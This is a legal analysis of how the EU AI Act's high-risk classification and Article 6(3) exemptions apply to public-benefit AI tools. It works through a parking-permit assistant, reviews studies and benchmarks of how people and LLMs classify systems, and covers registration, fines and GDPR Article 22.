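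The case handler's check works better for summaries of interviews than for summaries of medical reports. An official who attended the interview may remember that the applicant mentioned two bad days a week and notice that the summary omits this, though this is less likely if the official reads it two weeks and 40 interviews later. The Commission requires a review of the "relevant information" in the medical reports, but an official who has read only the summary does not know which relevant information it has left out.

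Reading the reports in full would solve this problem, but if a case handler has to read all 60 pages of reports in a file, the summary saves little time, which is most of the reason for buying the tool. A case handler who opens only the pages the summary cites can catch a misquotation but not an omission. Researchers have measured how often language models make such errors, but the legal difficulty arises even with a perfectly accurate tool, because the tool is intended to select information.

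A summary is more neutral when people choose its categories in advance. A tool that lists the date, author, diagnosis and medication for every report still selects information, but it applies the same categories to every claimant. This comes close to turning unstructured data into structured data, which recital 53 permits. A tool instructed to "summarise the points relevant to eligibility" has to select the facts that matter under the benefits law. A provider that wants the exemption would do better to fix the categories than to rely on a sentence in the manual telling officials to read the original.

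The best defence of the Commission's position begins with recital 53, which lists "text and speech processing" among the preparatory tasks. Summarising is a form of text processing, and the legislature evidently did not think that every tool that handles the content of a file influences the decision. The Commission can also point out that an official who works from the reports still makes the assessment, unlike one who checks a recommended refusal. On this view, the human work in the exempt examples shows that the tool's task is limited, and is not a safeguard added afterwards.

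A comparison with manual note-taking also supports the Commission's position. Without the tool, the case handler would type notes during the interview and would also leave things out, perhaps more than the tool does, because it is hard to listen and type at once. Requiring a conformity assessment for software that replaces those notes could leave claimants no better off, and small offices might go without the software.

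This defence is convincing for translation, reasonably strong for interviews that the case handler attends, and weakest for medical reports. The recital mentions text processing alongside indexing and searching as part of "smart solutions for file handling", but condensing the main evidence of a disability goes further than indexing or searching. The defence also assumes that the official actually makes the assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers of high-risk systems must enable users to be aware of automation bias. The provider of an exempt summary tool has no such duty, even though the exemption assumes that officials will not simply trust the summary.

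If the Commission keeps the example of medical reports, it should at least limit the example to tools that either extract fixed categories of information or show the source of every statement and list the passages they left out. Until then, an office that uses free-form summaries of medical evidence can cite the example, but it should be able to show that its case handlers read the reports.

### Profiling

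A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, however limited its task. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: automated processing, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of an individual, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI system always involves automated processing, so the provider only has to examine the other two elements. According to the Commission, an evaluation must include some form of prediction, assessment or judgement.

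The profiling rule in Article 6(3) applies only to systems that have a listed use, so profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. A tax office's model for selecting returns to audit may profile taxpayers and still be low-risk under the AI Act, though the GDPR still applies.

The Commission applies the definition to customs software that estimates whether goods entering the EU break the rules. The software uses information about the businesses involved, including the container number, description of the goods, route and payment method. The Commission considers that this is not profiling, because the software assesses a consignment and not a person. That conclusion is sound for those data, but it would not hold if the software also used past declarations to calculate how reliable a sole trader was, since reliability is one of the aspects the definition names.

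Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling either. A pension office might separate applicants under 67 from older ones because different forms apply to them. The software uses personal data but draws no conclusion about anyone. If the office used the same two groups to predict who will soon need long-term care, it would be evaluating people's health, and the sorting would become profiling. According to the Commission, whether a classification counts as profiling depends on its purpose, so a provider cannot tell from the data alone.

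In the recruitment example, an employer uses software to find deviations from its earlier hiring decisions before recruitment is complete. This could fall under the exemption for decision patterns, but the Commission considers it profiling because the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The rule also covers people other than those the office decides about, so a benefit agency could lose the exemption for a quality-assurance tool that profiles its case handlers, even if the tool never evaluates a claimant.

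This does not obviously fit with recital 53, which cites a tool that checks whether a teacher has deviated from their usual grading pattern. Such a tool analyses part of the teacher's performance at work. The two examples are compatible if the tool examines only the grades and leaves any judgement about the teacher to a person, but a monthly list of the strictest teachers would be hard to defend on that basis. An agency that wants to check the consistency of its decisions can reduce the problem by grouping them by type of claim or time period and leaving out the official's name.

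The rule on profiling also limits what an exempt summary may contain. A tool that repeats a doctor's opinion that the patient can work four hours a day processes health data but makes no assessment of its own. If the tool infers from several reports that the patient "could probably work part-time", it is evaluating the patient's health and ability to work. It then loses the exemption both because this evaluation is profiling and because the inference is not a preparatory task.

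The rule has no exception for trivial profiling. If a tool that sorts benefit applications also guesses each applicant's preferred language from their name, it predicts a personal preference, which the definition of profiling covers. The whole tool would then be high-risk on a literal reading, although the worst likely result is a letter in the wrong language. The office can avoid this by asking for the preferred language on the form. A strict rule does save providers and authorities from arguing about how much profiling is too much.

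### Combined systems and agents

The European Commission classifies modules that work together according to their joint output, so a provider cannot split a high-risk tool into parts and claim an exemption for each. Under paragraph 90, a component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption when it is part of such a combination.

An agent that handles applications for a care allowance might translate the application, extract the household's income, find the relevant provisions and draft a recommendation. The first three tasks could each be exempt on their own, but the recommendation could not, so the agent as a whole is high-risk. Removing the recommendation may not change this. If the agent displays the household's income next to the legal limit and colours it red when it is too high, the combined output amounts to an evaluation of the claim, even though no single component was built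 to make one.

The accumulation of errors across steps is also a practical reason to assess the components together. If an agent carries out five steps, each correct in 98% of files, and the errors are independent, all five are correct in only about 90% of files (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). A provider that looked only at the individual steps could underestimate how often files reach the case handler with an error.

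Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence the case. A component that books appointments for applicants would normally meet this test, but one that extracts income figures and passes them to a scoring model would not, even though data extraction is a standard example of a procedural task. Freshfields therefore describes the scope for separable components as limited in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

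It is unclear how far "feed" extends, for example when a case handler reads an income figure in one program and types it into another that calculates a risk score. The figure reaches the score just as it would if the programs were linked, but it would be odd if manual copying made the first program high-risk, since almost any scanner could then lose its exemption. In paragraph 75, the Commission refers to components that are "configured" for a listed use. This suggests that tools form one system only if they were set up to work together, and that an official does not combine them just by using both.

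The wording on agents in paragraph 90 also needs correction. Paragraph 75 applies the rule to agents only where their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 omits this condition and refers to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", which read alone could deny an exemption to any component of any agent. It also cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, evidently in error for paragraph 75. The narrower wording of paragraph 75 makes more sense, because connecting two harmless functions does not influence anyone's claim.

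The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry notes that many agents only transfer information, handle documents or coordinate work, while people make the final decisions. It argues that such agents should not count as high-risk merely because several AI components interact. This is right if the agent's combined task is limited. But leaving the final decision to a human is not enough on its own, because the care-allowance agent also leaves the decision to an official.

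The Chamber also fears that profiling by one component could make every connected system high-risk. If an agent contains a component that predicts fraud, the combined system profiles claimants and cannot be exempt, so the requirements also cover its translation component. They need not cover the same translation product when its vendor sells it separately to another office. Making this explicit in the final guidelines would answer much of the objection.

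BSA objects that the rule treats the developer of a component as if it had developed the larger high-risk system. BSA has reason for concern, because paragraph 90 is worded so that the component itself is not exempt. But a vendor that sells a translation tool for general use has not developed another organisation's eligibility agent, so it is not the agent's provider, and it often cannot know that the agent exists. Responsibility for the combination should fall on whoever puts it together for the listed use, which may be a public office. For example, if a benefit agency buys exempt translation and search tools from two vendors, and its staff connect them to a language model that recommends whether to grant each claim, the agency has built a high-risk system and is its provider.

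## A worked classification, and how reliably people classify their own systems

In this invented example, a town gives parking permits to disabled residents, who may then use reserved bays and park in the centre for free. Applicants send a form, proof of address and a doctor's letter, and they qualify if they permanently cannot walk more than 100 metres without stopping. The town's IT department builds an assistant for the two case handlers on a commercial language model, so the town is both provider and deployer. The assistant is an AI system, a public authority uses it, and the applicants are natural persons. Whether point 5(a) of Annex III can apply therefore depends on whether the permit is an essential public assistance benefit or service.

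### Whether the permit is an essential benefit

The European Commission's draft guidelines do not mention parking permits. The Commission describes their list of benefits and services as illustrative, and the closest entries are invalidity benefits and social assistance services.

Recital 58 refers to dependence and full participation in society, and both fit the permit well. A woman who cannot walk from the ordinary car park to the clinic needs a reserved bay to get there, and only the town can give her access to one. The free parking also saves her money.

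On the other hand, recital 9 of the AI Omnibus lists eligibility tools for various public permits and licences as examples of systems that are not high-risk. A permit lifts a restriction, and the town pays the holder nothing. A waived parking fee also resembles tax remission, which the Commission excludes from point 5(a).

The arguments for inclusion seem somewhat stronger. The Omnibus recital refers only to permits in general, and the town does more than lift a restriction, since it reserves bays for people because of their disability. But a provider could defend the view that the permit is not an essential benefit, which would put every version of the assistant outside point 5(a), even one that recommends refusals.

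### Seven versions of the assistant

The table assumes that the permit is an essential benefit. The first four versions then have a listed use and need an exemption under Article 6(3) to stay low-risk.

| What the assistant does | Question that decides its class | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Files each document in a fixed folder | Does it sort by type of document or by value as evidence? | By type, so it is exempt |
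| 2. Flags missing forms | Does it check whether a document is there or whether it is good enough? | Whether it is there, so it is exempt |
| 3. Summarises the doctor's letter | Does it only condense the letter, and does the case handler still review the original? | Yes to both, so it is exempt |
| 4. Quotes the general rules | Does it apply the rules to the applicant? | No, so it is exempt |
| 5. Proposes approval or refusal | Does it evaluate eligibility? | Yes, so it is high-risk |
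| 6. Works as an agent that does the first four tasks and drafts the decision | Does the combined output materially influence the decision? | Yes, so it is high-risk |
| 7. Handles parking permits for company vehicles only | Does it assess people's claims to essential assistance? | No, so it is outside point 5(a) |

Some doubt remains about each answer. The filing version would be harder to defend as exempt if the town added a folder for outdated evidence, because the Commission does not allow an exempt filing tool to hide documents. A case handler who rarely opened that folder would not see a three-year-old letter about a permanent condition, even though it may be as informative as a new one.

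The Commission writes only that a tool for flagging incomplete forms "could be classified" as procedural. If the town requires the doctor to state how far the applicant can walk, a doctor might write that the applicant has to rest twice between her front door and the gate. A tool that checks for a distance in metres would flag the statement as missing, and the town would return an application that a case handler might have accepted. The tool is more likely to qualify for the exemption if it checks only for blank fields and missing attachments.

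The summary is exempt by analogy with the Commission's example of medical reports, which concerns healthcare benefits. The doctor's letter is only a page long, so a case handler can realistically read it, but there is also little reason to summarise it. The risk is that the assistant changes the one fact that decides most applications. If the doctor writes "50 to 150 metres, depending on the day" and the assistant turns this into "about 100 metres", it has assessed the evidence.

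The classification of the version that quotes the rules is uncertain because of how the assistant selects them. A case handler can search for the section on temporary impairments and draw their own conclusion. If the assistant reads the file and displays that section unprompted, it suggests that this applicant's impairment is temporary, which is more than general information.

The version that proposes an outcome does not qualify for an exemption, because it makes a specific recommendation and evaluates the applicant's health, which is profiling. The only serious doubt is whether the permit is an essential benefit. The answer matters most for this version because it determines whether the full high-risk requirements apply or almost none.

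The agent's class could depend on the order of work. If it drafts a refusal before the case handler has decided, it has proposed an outcome. If the case handler enters "refuse" before the agent writes the letter, a person has chosen the outcome, but the agent still has to supply the reasons, which goes beyond improving finished work. The town would have a better argument if the case handler wrote the outcome and the reasons and the agent only put them into the standard letter, although the draft's broad wording on agents leaves some doubt even then.

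Some applicants for company permits may be natural persons, such as a self-employed plumber. This probably doesn't change the classification, because a space for a work van is hardly essential assistance. It is a more serious problem if the town keeps one assistant for both company and disabled permits, because disabled permits then remain part of its intended purpose. The town would need a separate version with its own instructions.

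### How experts and practitioners manage

The town's IT staff would have to answer these questions largely by themselves, and specialists have found similar ones difficult. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, reviewed 106 business systems while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. Its white paper, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and left the other 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included some in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

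These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to the notes to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, most of the systems came from industry, missing information about some of them added to the unclear cases, and the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemptions. Four of the seven answers about the parking assistant depend on those exemptions.

The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the Act as adopted. It classified the highest-risk use of each of 628 German AI startups, combining legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. Of the other 559, it classed 25.4% as high-risk and 48.3% as low-risk, and the rest had transparency obligations. The smaller share of unclear cases may mean that the final text is easier to apply, but the two studies' samples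 and methods differ too much to establish this. Neither study could compare its answers with rulings by courts or authorities.

Classifying systems seems to require both technical and legal knowledge. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which also used a draft of the Act, reports that only the research team's computer scientists recognised some systems as high-risk, while the team needed its legal scholar to recognise others.

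The most direct evidence on how people classify their own systems comes from *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), which tested an online questionnaire based on the Act's classification rules with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Two legal experts checked the questionnaire. The questionnaire covered, in order, the Act's scope, the definition of AI, prohibited practices, product law, the uses in Annex III, the exemptions, profiling and transparency. Users could open definitions, worked examples, the legal text and an expert's contact details.

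In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real system while researchers watched. The systems included an internal chatbot on cybersecurity and software for detecting fights in video from trains. Ten of the 11 later answered a survey, and half of those who rated the statement agreed that they felt confident using the questionnaire alone. In the second phase, 67 employees worked alone while software logged their clicks. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about product law and third-party assessments.

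That question would rarely be a problem for a town hall, but other problems the researchers observed would apply there too. Participants struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, a description that fits the parking agent. On prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong class. Some also continued with an answer they were unsure of. A town that wrongly decided its permit was not an essential benefit would never reach the questions on exemptions and profiling, where it might have noticed the mistake.

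Schnitzer and colleagues report misclassifications but no error rate, so the study does not show how often employees chose the right class. Their confidence is not a reliable measure of accuracy, since a person who misunderstands a definition may still feel sure of the answer. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only about 9% of the 67 opened the contact details. Some of the others may not have needed help, but an office that only provides a phone number cannot assume that staff will call when they should. The study also covered only one industrial company. The researchers argue that employees working without their colleagues' expertise resemble staff in small firms and public institutions, which is plausible but untested.

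### Asking an AI assistant

The town might ask a chatbot instead. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 open questions about the Act. Five were specialised assistants entered by four companies and a university lab, and three were general-purpose systems included for comparison. A language model marked each answer against criteria that a human author had written. A human reviewer checked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with all of them.

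The strict measure counted an answer only if it met every criterion. In the simpler of two test modes, scores ranged from 62.7% to 90.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a basic tool for searching the Act's text, scored 89.4%, almost as high as the best specialised assistant. In the second mode, a simulated user objected after a long conversation that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with the search tool scored highest in this mode, at 89.1%. Two specialised assistants did better in the overall ranking, which also rewarded brevity, speed and precise references. Nearly every answer sounded professional, so tone did not indicate quality.

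The assistants failed most often on questions about the exemptions. One asked whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use in Annex III is high-risk. The benchmark required a clear "no" and counted "not necessarily" as wrong, and the assistants failed in 45 of 48 judgements. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" is the better answer, because the exemption depends on context. The parking assistant's filing function, for example, is exempt on its own but not as part of the agent, and profiling would also cancel the exemption. The scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of whether the assistants understand the exemptions.

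Another benchmark question resembles the reuse of the assistant for company vehicles. An organisation wants to use a high-risk system for a purpose outside the system's intended use, and its lawyers say that the new purpose is not high-risk. The official answer is that the organisation need not keep logs. The assistant with the best overall score answered that it must keep them for at least six months, and the assistants failed in 39 of 48 judgements. The official answer is also debatable here, because the provider's intended purpose still includes the high-risk use. The benchmark covers the law only as of 1 May 2026, before the AI Omnibus and the Commission's draft on classification.

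*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could classify AI systems by risk level. It used one model to write 339 short descriptions of systems, each for a given level, and a smaller model to guess the level with access to the Act's text. The smaller model's F1 score was 0.85 for high-risk systems but only 0.45 for minimal-risk ones. F1 combines the share of guesses for a level that were right with the share of systems at that level that the model found. The model recognised just 29% of the minimal-risk systems and assigned too many descriptions to the "limited" level.

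This may exaggerate how cautious such models are. The researchers asked the model to consider potential misuse and civil liberties, although the Act classifies mainly by intended purpose. They also tied the "limited" level partly to Article 10 on data governance, which is a requirement for high-risk systems, so the boundary that the model missed was not quite the Act's.

An assistant can also classify a tool only from the description it is given. If the town describes its agent as "software for drafting letters", even an excellent assistant will probably call it low-risk. The benchmark's simulated user did not press for a particular result, but a real provider might keep rephrasing the question until the answer is convenient.

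### A definition of risk without a method

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act gives no method for calculating risk, and Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of the definition allows several answers.

The town could truthfully report very different probabilities of error, depending on which event it chooses. Suppose the version that proposes outcomes wrongly recommends refusal in one of every 200 applications, and the town receives 300 applications a year. The probability of a wrong recommendation is 0.5% for a single application, but the probability of at least one during the year is about 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) if the errors are independent.

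The result also depends on how the town estimates a rare error. In a pilot with 100 applications, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no wrong refusals (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If it saw none, a frequentist, who estimates probability from observed frequency, could put the risk at zero. A Bayesian who initially treated every error rate as equally likely would estimate about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the frequentist approach gives providers an incentive to collect little data, and they recommend making estimates under several interpretations of probability.

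Severity is even harder to measure, because many rights have no price. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such harm, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 for an unlawful transfer of his personal data. Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank harms. The town, for example, could agree that losing a permit is worse than waiting two more weeks for one, without pricing either.

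Finally, someone has to combine the two. The usual formula for expected risk multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A two-week delay with a probability of 5% and a severity of 2 out of 100 scores 0.10 when the two are multiplied. A wrongful refusal with a probability of 0.1% and a severity of 60 scores only 0.06, so the delay appears to be the bigger problem. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead implies a severity-first approach, which identifies the gravest harms before considering their probability. Under that approach, the town would examine the refusals first.

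How much the lack of a method matters for classifying a particular tool depends on how Article 6(3) is read. Gasiola and colleagues read it as requiring a concrete risk assessment from anyone who wants the exemption. Under the Commission's draft, a provider only has to apply the four conditions and the rule on profiling, so the town would not need to estimate probabilities for the filing version. On this reading, the lack of a method matters more when the Commission revises Annex III and when providers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks. The Commission's reading gives providers less room to choose convenient numbers, but they still write the description of the tool's task.

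### Who gains from a low classification

The provider makes the first classification and avoids most of the compliance work if it classifies the system as low-risk. In the town, the IT department that describes the assistant would also have to prepare the technical documentation and the conformity assessment if the assistant were high-risk, even though only two people use it. Even staff acting in good faith therefore have a reason to stop looking once they find an acceptable argument for the exemption on a doubtful question, such as whether a summary is neutral.

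The incentive is strongest when the town decides whether the permit is an essential benefit. Deciding that it is not saves the most work, because the town then doesn't even have to document and register an exemption. Without those records, this decision is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

Providers also have reasons not to understate a system's risk. An authority can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A vendor may lose public customers if its classification looks careless, and a cautious legal department may prefer too many safeguards to a dispute. These pressures are weaker when a town builds a tool for itself, because it has no customers to question the classification.

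The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has looked at how organisations assess their own systems. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* (2025) reports that the agency drew on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts working in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and social benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA's press release says that many of those working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce the risks to fundamental rights systematically. Cornelia Riehle, summarising the report for the legal journal eucrim, writes that self-assessments often fall short because of gaps in knowledge and the potential for minimal compliance. In a formal opinion in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the agency calls for avoiding loopholes through the Article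 6(3) "filter".

The interviews support the concern about self-assessment, but neither they nor the other studies measure how often providers choose too low a class. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the mistakes they saw to misunderstandings and uncertainty, and the appliedAI Institute classified the startups itself. A direct test would compare providers' own classifications with those of outsiders who have nothing to gain. The EU database could supply some cases, but only those in which the provider claimed an exemption.

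The town could run a small version of this test before launch. A lawyer and a technician from a neighbouring town could separately classify the assistant, using the instructions and a demonstration but without seeing the IT department's conclusion. If they call the agent high-risk while the IT department calls it a drafting aid, the town knows which part of its description to re-examine.

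## Legal duties that remain for a low-risk tool

A town that classifies its parking assistant as low-risk still has legal duties, only some of which come from the AI Act. Its duties under the Act depend on why the tool is low-risk. Data protection and administrative law apply whatever the reason and can be much more demanding.

### The assessment of an exempt tool

A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment before it places the tool on the market or puts it into service, and must give the document to a national authority on request. The Act does not specify the contents. In paragraph 115 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission lists four:

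- a description of the tool's intended purpose
- an explanation of why the tool would otherwise be high-risk under Article 6(2)
- the exemption condition or conditions that apply, and why
- an explanation of why the tool does not profile anyone.

One page would be enough for the version of the parking assistant that only files documents. An inspector can compare that page with what the software does, for instance by uploading a three-year-old doctor's letter and checking where the software puts it.

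Without an explanation of why the tool would otherwise be high-risk, a reader cannot tell whether the provider considered every relevant entry in Annex III. For example, a benefit agency's routing tool may affect case handlers as well as claimants, and an assessment that discusses only claimants would overlook point 4(b). Providers may be tempted to omit this explanation because they are arguing that the tool is not high-risk.

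If a tool's use is not listed in Annex III, its provider does not have to document why it considers the tool low-risk, because Article 6(4) covers only systems "referred to in Annex III". The provider of a tool that scores applications for taxi licences, for example, can launch it without a written assessment. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documentation kept under the Act. They can request the assessment of a tool that is listed in Annex III but exempt from the high-risk rules, but an assessment of the taxi tool may not exist.

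### What remains of registration

Article 49(2) requires the provider of an exempt tool to register itself and the tool in the EU database before launch. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the AI Omnibus, but the European Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. The provider must still enter its own details, the tool's name, intended purpose and status, and the exemption condition it relies on. The Act as originally adopted (European Union, 2024) also required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the Member States where the tool was available, but the Omnibus deleted both requirements.

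The public can read in the database entry that a tool performs a preparatory task, for example, but not why the provider thinks so. The entry also doesn't show which offices use the tool, because the Act requires public authorities to register only their use of high-risk systems. A claimant therefore has to ask her benefit agency whether it uses an exempt summary tool. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database. An office would do well to also require the full assessment in its contract, because the Act obliges the provider to show it only to national competent authorities.

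Even less is public about tools for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Article 49(4), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts their entries in a non-public section of the database and does not require the provider to state which exemption condition applies. It still refers to the deleted list of Member States, which is evidently an oversight.

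It is unclear when registration becomes compulsory. For listed uses, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The exemptions and the duty to document them are in Section 1, but the registration duty, Article 49, is in Section 5, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, a provider only has to register if it has concluded that Article 6(3) exempts its tool, and Article 6(3) does not apply yet. It therefore makes more sense to read the documentation and registration duties as both starting in December 2027.

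The 2030 deadline for older high-risk systems does not apply to low-risk tools, although the law firm summary *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026) describes it as covering any type of AI system intended for public authorities.

### Review by authorities and fines

If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to believe that an exempt tool is high-risk, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the tool proves to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance within a period that the authority sets. If the provider misses that deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the tool or order its withdrawal. The provider also faces fines if the authority establishes that it misclassified the tool to circumvent the requirements. A dated assessment that accurately describes the tool helps a provider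 show that it made an honest mistake.

Article 80 refers only to systems that the provider classified under Article 6(3). If a provider wrongly concluded that its tool's use was not listed, the authority would have to rely on Article 79, which covers any AI system that the authority has sufficient reason to consider a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority could still require the provider to comply, but it would have no assessment or database entry to start from. It may learn of the problem only through a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can make under Article 85, including a rejected applicant or a case handler.

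Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems and of the transparency duties in Article 50. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of these two amounts. In 2026 the European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. This reduced the maximum fine for a vendor with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

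National law determines the consequences of failing to document an exemption, register the exempt tool or support staff's AI literacy, because Article 99(4) does not list these breaches. Member States must provide for penalties or other measures, such as warnings, for any infringement of the Act. Each also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies. A town that builds its own tool might therefore receive an order to register it but no fine.

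A vendor faces stricter enforcement if it develops both the assistant and the general-purpose model underlying it. The Commission's AI Office is now generally the only authority that supervises the vendor's compliance for that assistant, and it can fine the vendor for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) omits. National authorities still supervise the public office that uses the assistant.

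### Staff literacy and transparency

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of every AI system. Since the Omnibus, they have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the system for them. They must consider these people's knowledge and experience, the context of use, and the people the system affects. The article expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Its first paragraph still binds providers and deployers, so Cooley understates what offices must do when it describes the duty as having shifted towards the Commission and the Member States, which now have to support these efforts.

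For the two case handlers who use the parking assistant, an hour comparing its summaries with real doctors' letters would fit this duty better than a general course on machine learning. An office that does nothing is in breach, even if its staff know a lot about AI.

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and concern only certain functions. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on them and that there is a voluntary code of practice for marking AI-generated content. Three of the duties are relevant to ordinary offices:

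- The provider of a chatbot for applicants must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a text generator must mark its output in a machine-readable format. This does not apply if the tool only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. A grammar checker qualifies for this exception, but a tool that writes a whole refusal letter from three keywords does not.
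- A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. It need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

An applicant can still receive a refusal without learning that a tool scored the application. Article 50 does not require disclosure here because the score is not synthetic content, the applicant never interacts with the tool, and the office does not publish the letter. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only for certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. Some national laws go further, as Article 50(6) allows. In France, for example, an authority must generally state in an individual decision that it is based on algorithmic processing, and must explain the main rules of that processing on request.

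The table compares the duties for the three ways a tool can stay out of the high-risk class.

| Duty | Not an AI system | AI system, use not listed | Listed use, exempt under Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment (Article 6(4)) | No | No | Provider |
| Registration (Article 49(2)) | No | No | Provider |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | No | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer |
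| Transparency (Article 50) | No | For the functions it names | For the functions it names |
| Specific procedure for reviewing the classification (Article 80) | No | No; Article 79 may apply | Yes |
| GDPR | If the tool processes personal data | If the tool processes personal data | If the tool processes personal data |
| Administrative law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Act leaves most other safeguards for low-risk tools voluntary, including the codes of conduct that Article 95 encourages.

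### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR applies whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke the right first. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards. A public office will usually need such a law, because a permit, for example, is not a contract, and people who depend on one can hardly refuse consent freely.

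The Court's judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) means that Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even if an official signs the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone who was then refused a loan. It told the applicant the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

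The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the applicant could not obtain the relevant information from SCHUFA and the bank generally would not have it.

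It is unclear how far the ruling applies to public offices. Its reference to contracts probably reflects the facts of the case, since Article 22 covers legal effects of every kind. It may matter more that one company produced the score and another made the decision. If a national transport agency scored taxi drivers and a town refused licences largely because of those scores, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA's. A town that runs the tool itself is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that concerned the Court largely disappears.

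Even then, the town's decision may be based solely on automated processing. According to guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement does not count if someone routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Much therefore depends on how heavily the case handlers rely on the score, and the Court set no numerical threshold for this. Suppose the town's tool marks 50 of 400 taxi licence applications as unreliable, and case handlers refuse 48 of the 50. This 96% agreement rate could mean that the case handlers relied too heavily on the tool, or that the tool was right. The town can defend itself if the files show what the case handlers checked and which facts justified each refusal. If the files contain only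 the score, the town will struggle to show that anyone made a real assessment.

A tool can be low-risk under the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The table shows this for decisions that each have legal effects for an individual.

| Tool and its use | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi licence score that case handlers follow almost automatically | Low-risk, use not listed | Probably applies |
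| The same score, but case handlers investigate each application themselves | Low-risk, use not listed | Does not apply |
| Recommendation on unemployment benefit that case handlers examine thoroughly | High-risk | Probably does not apply |
| Hand-coded rule table that sends out refusals without review | Not an AI system | Applies |

Better human review can bring the taxi tool outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change the tool's class under the AI Act. The rule table produces decisions without human involvement, so an office that uses it needs a law authorising fully automated decisions. German administrative procedure law, for instance, allows such decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment.

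The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act, the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special rules such as those on bias testing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package of digital legislation. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The existing wording applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change. Even if adopted, the clarification on contracts would make little difference to permits and benefits.

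### What the office has to explain

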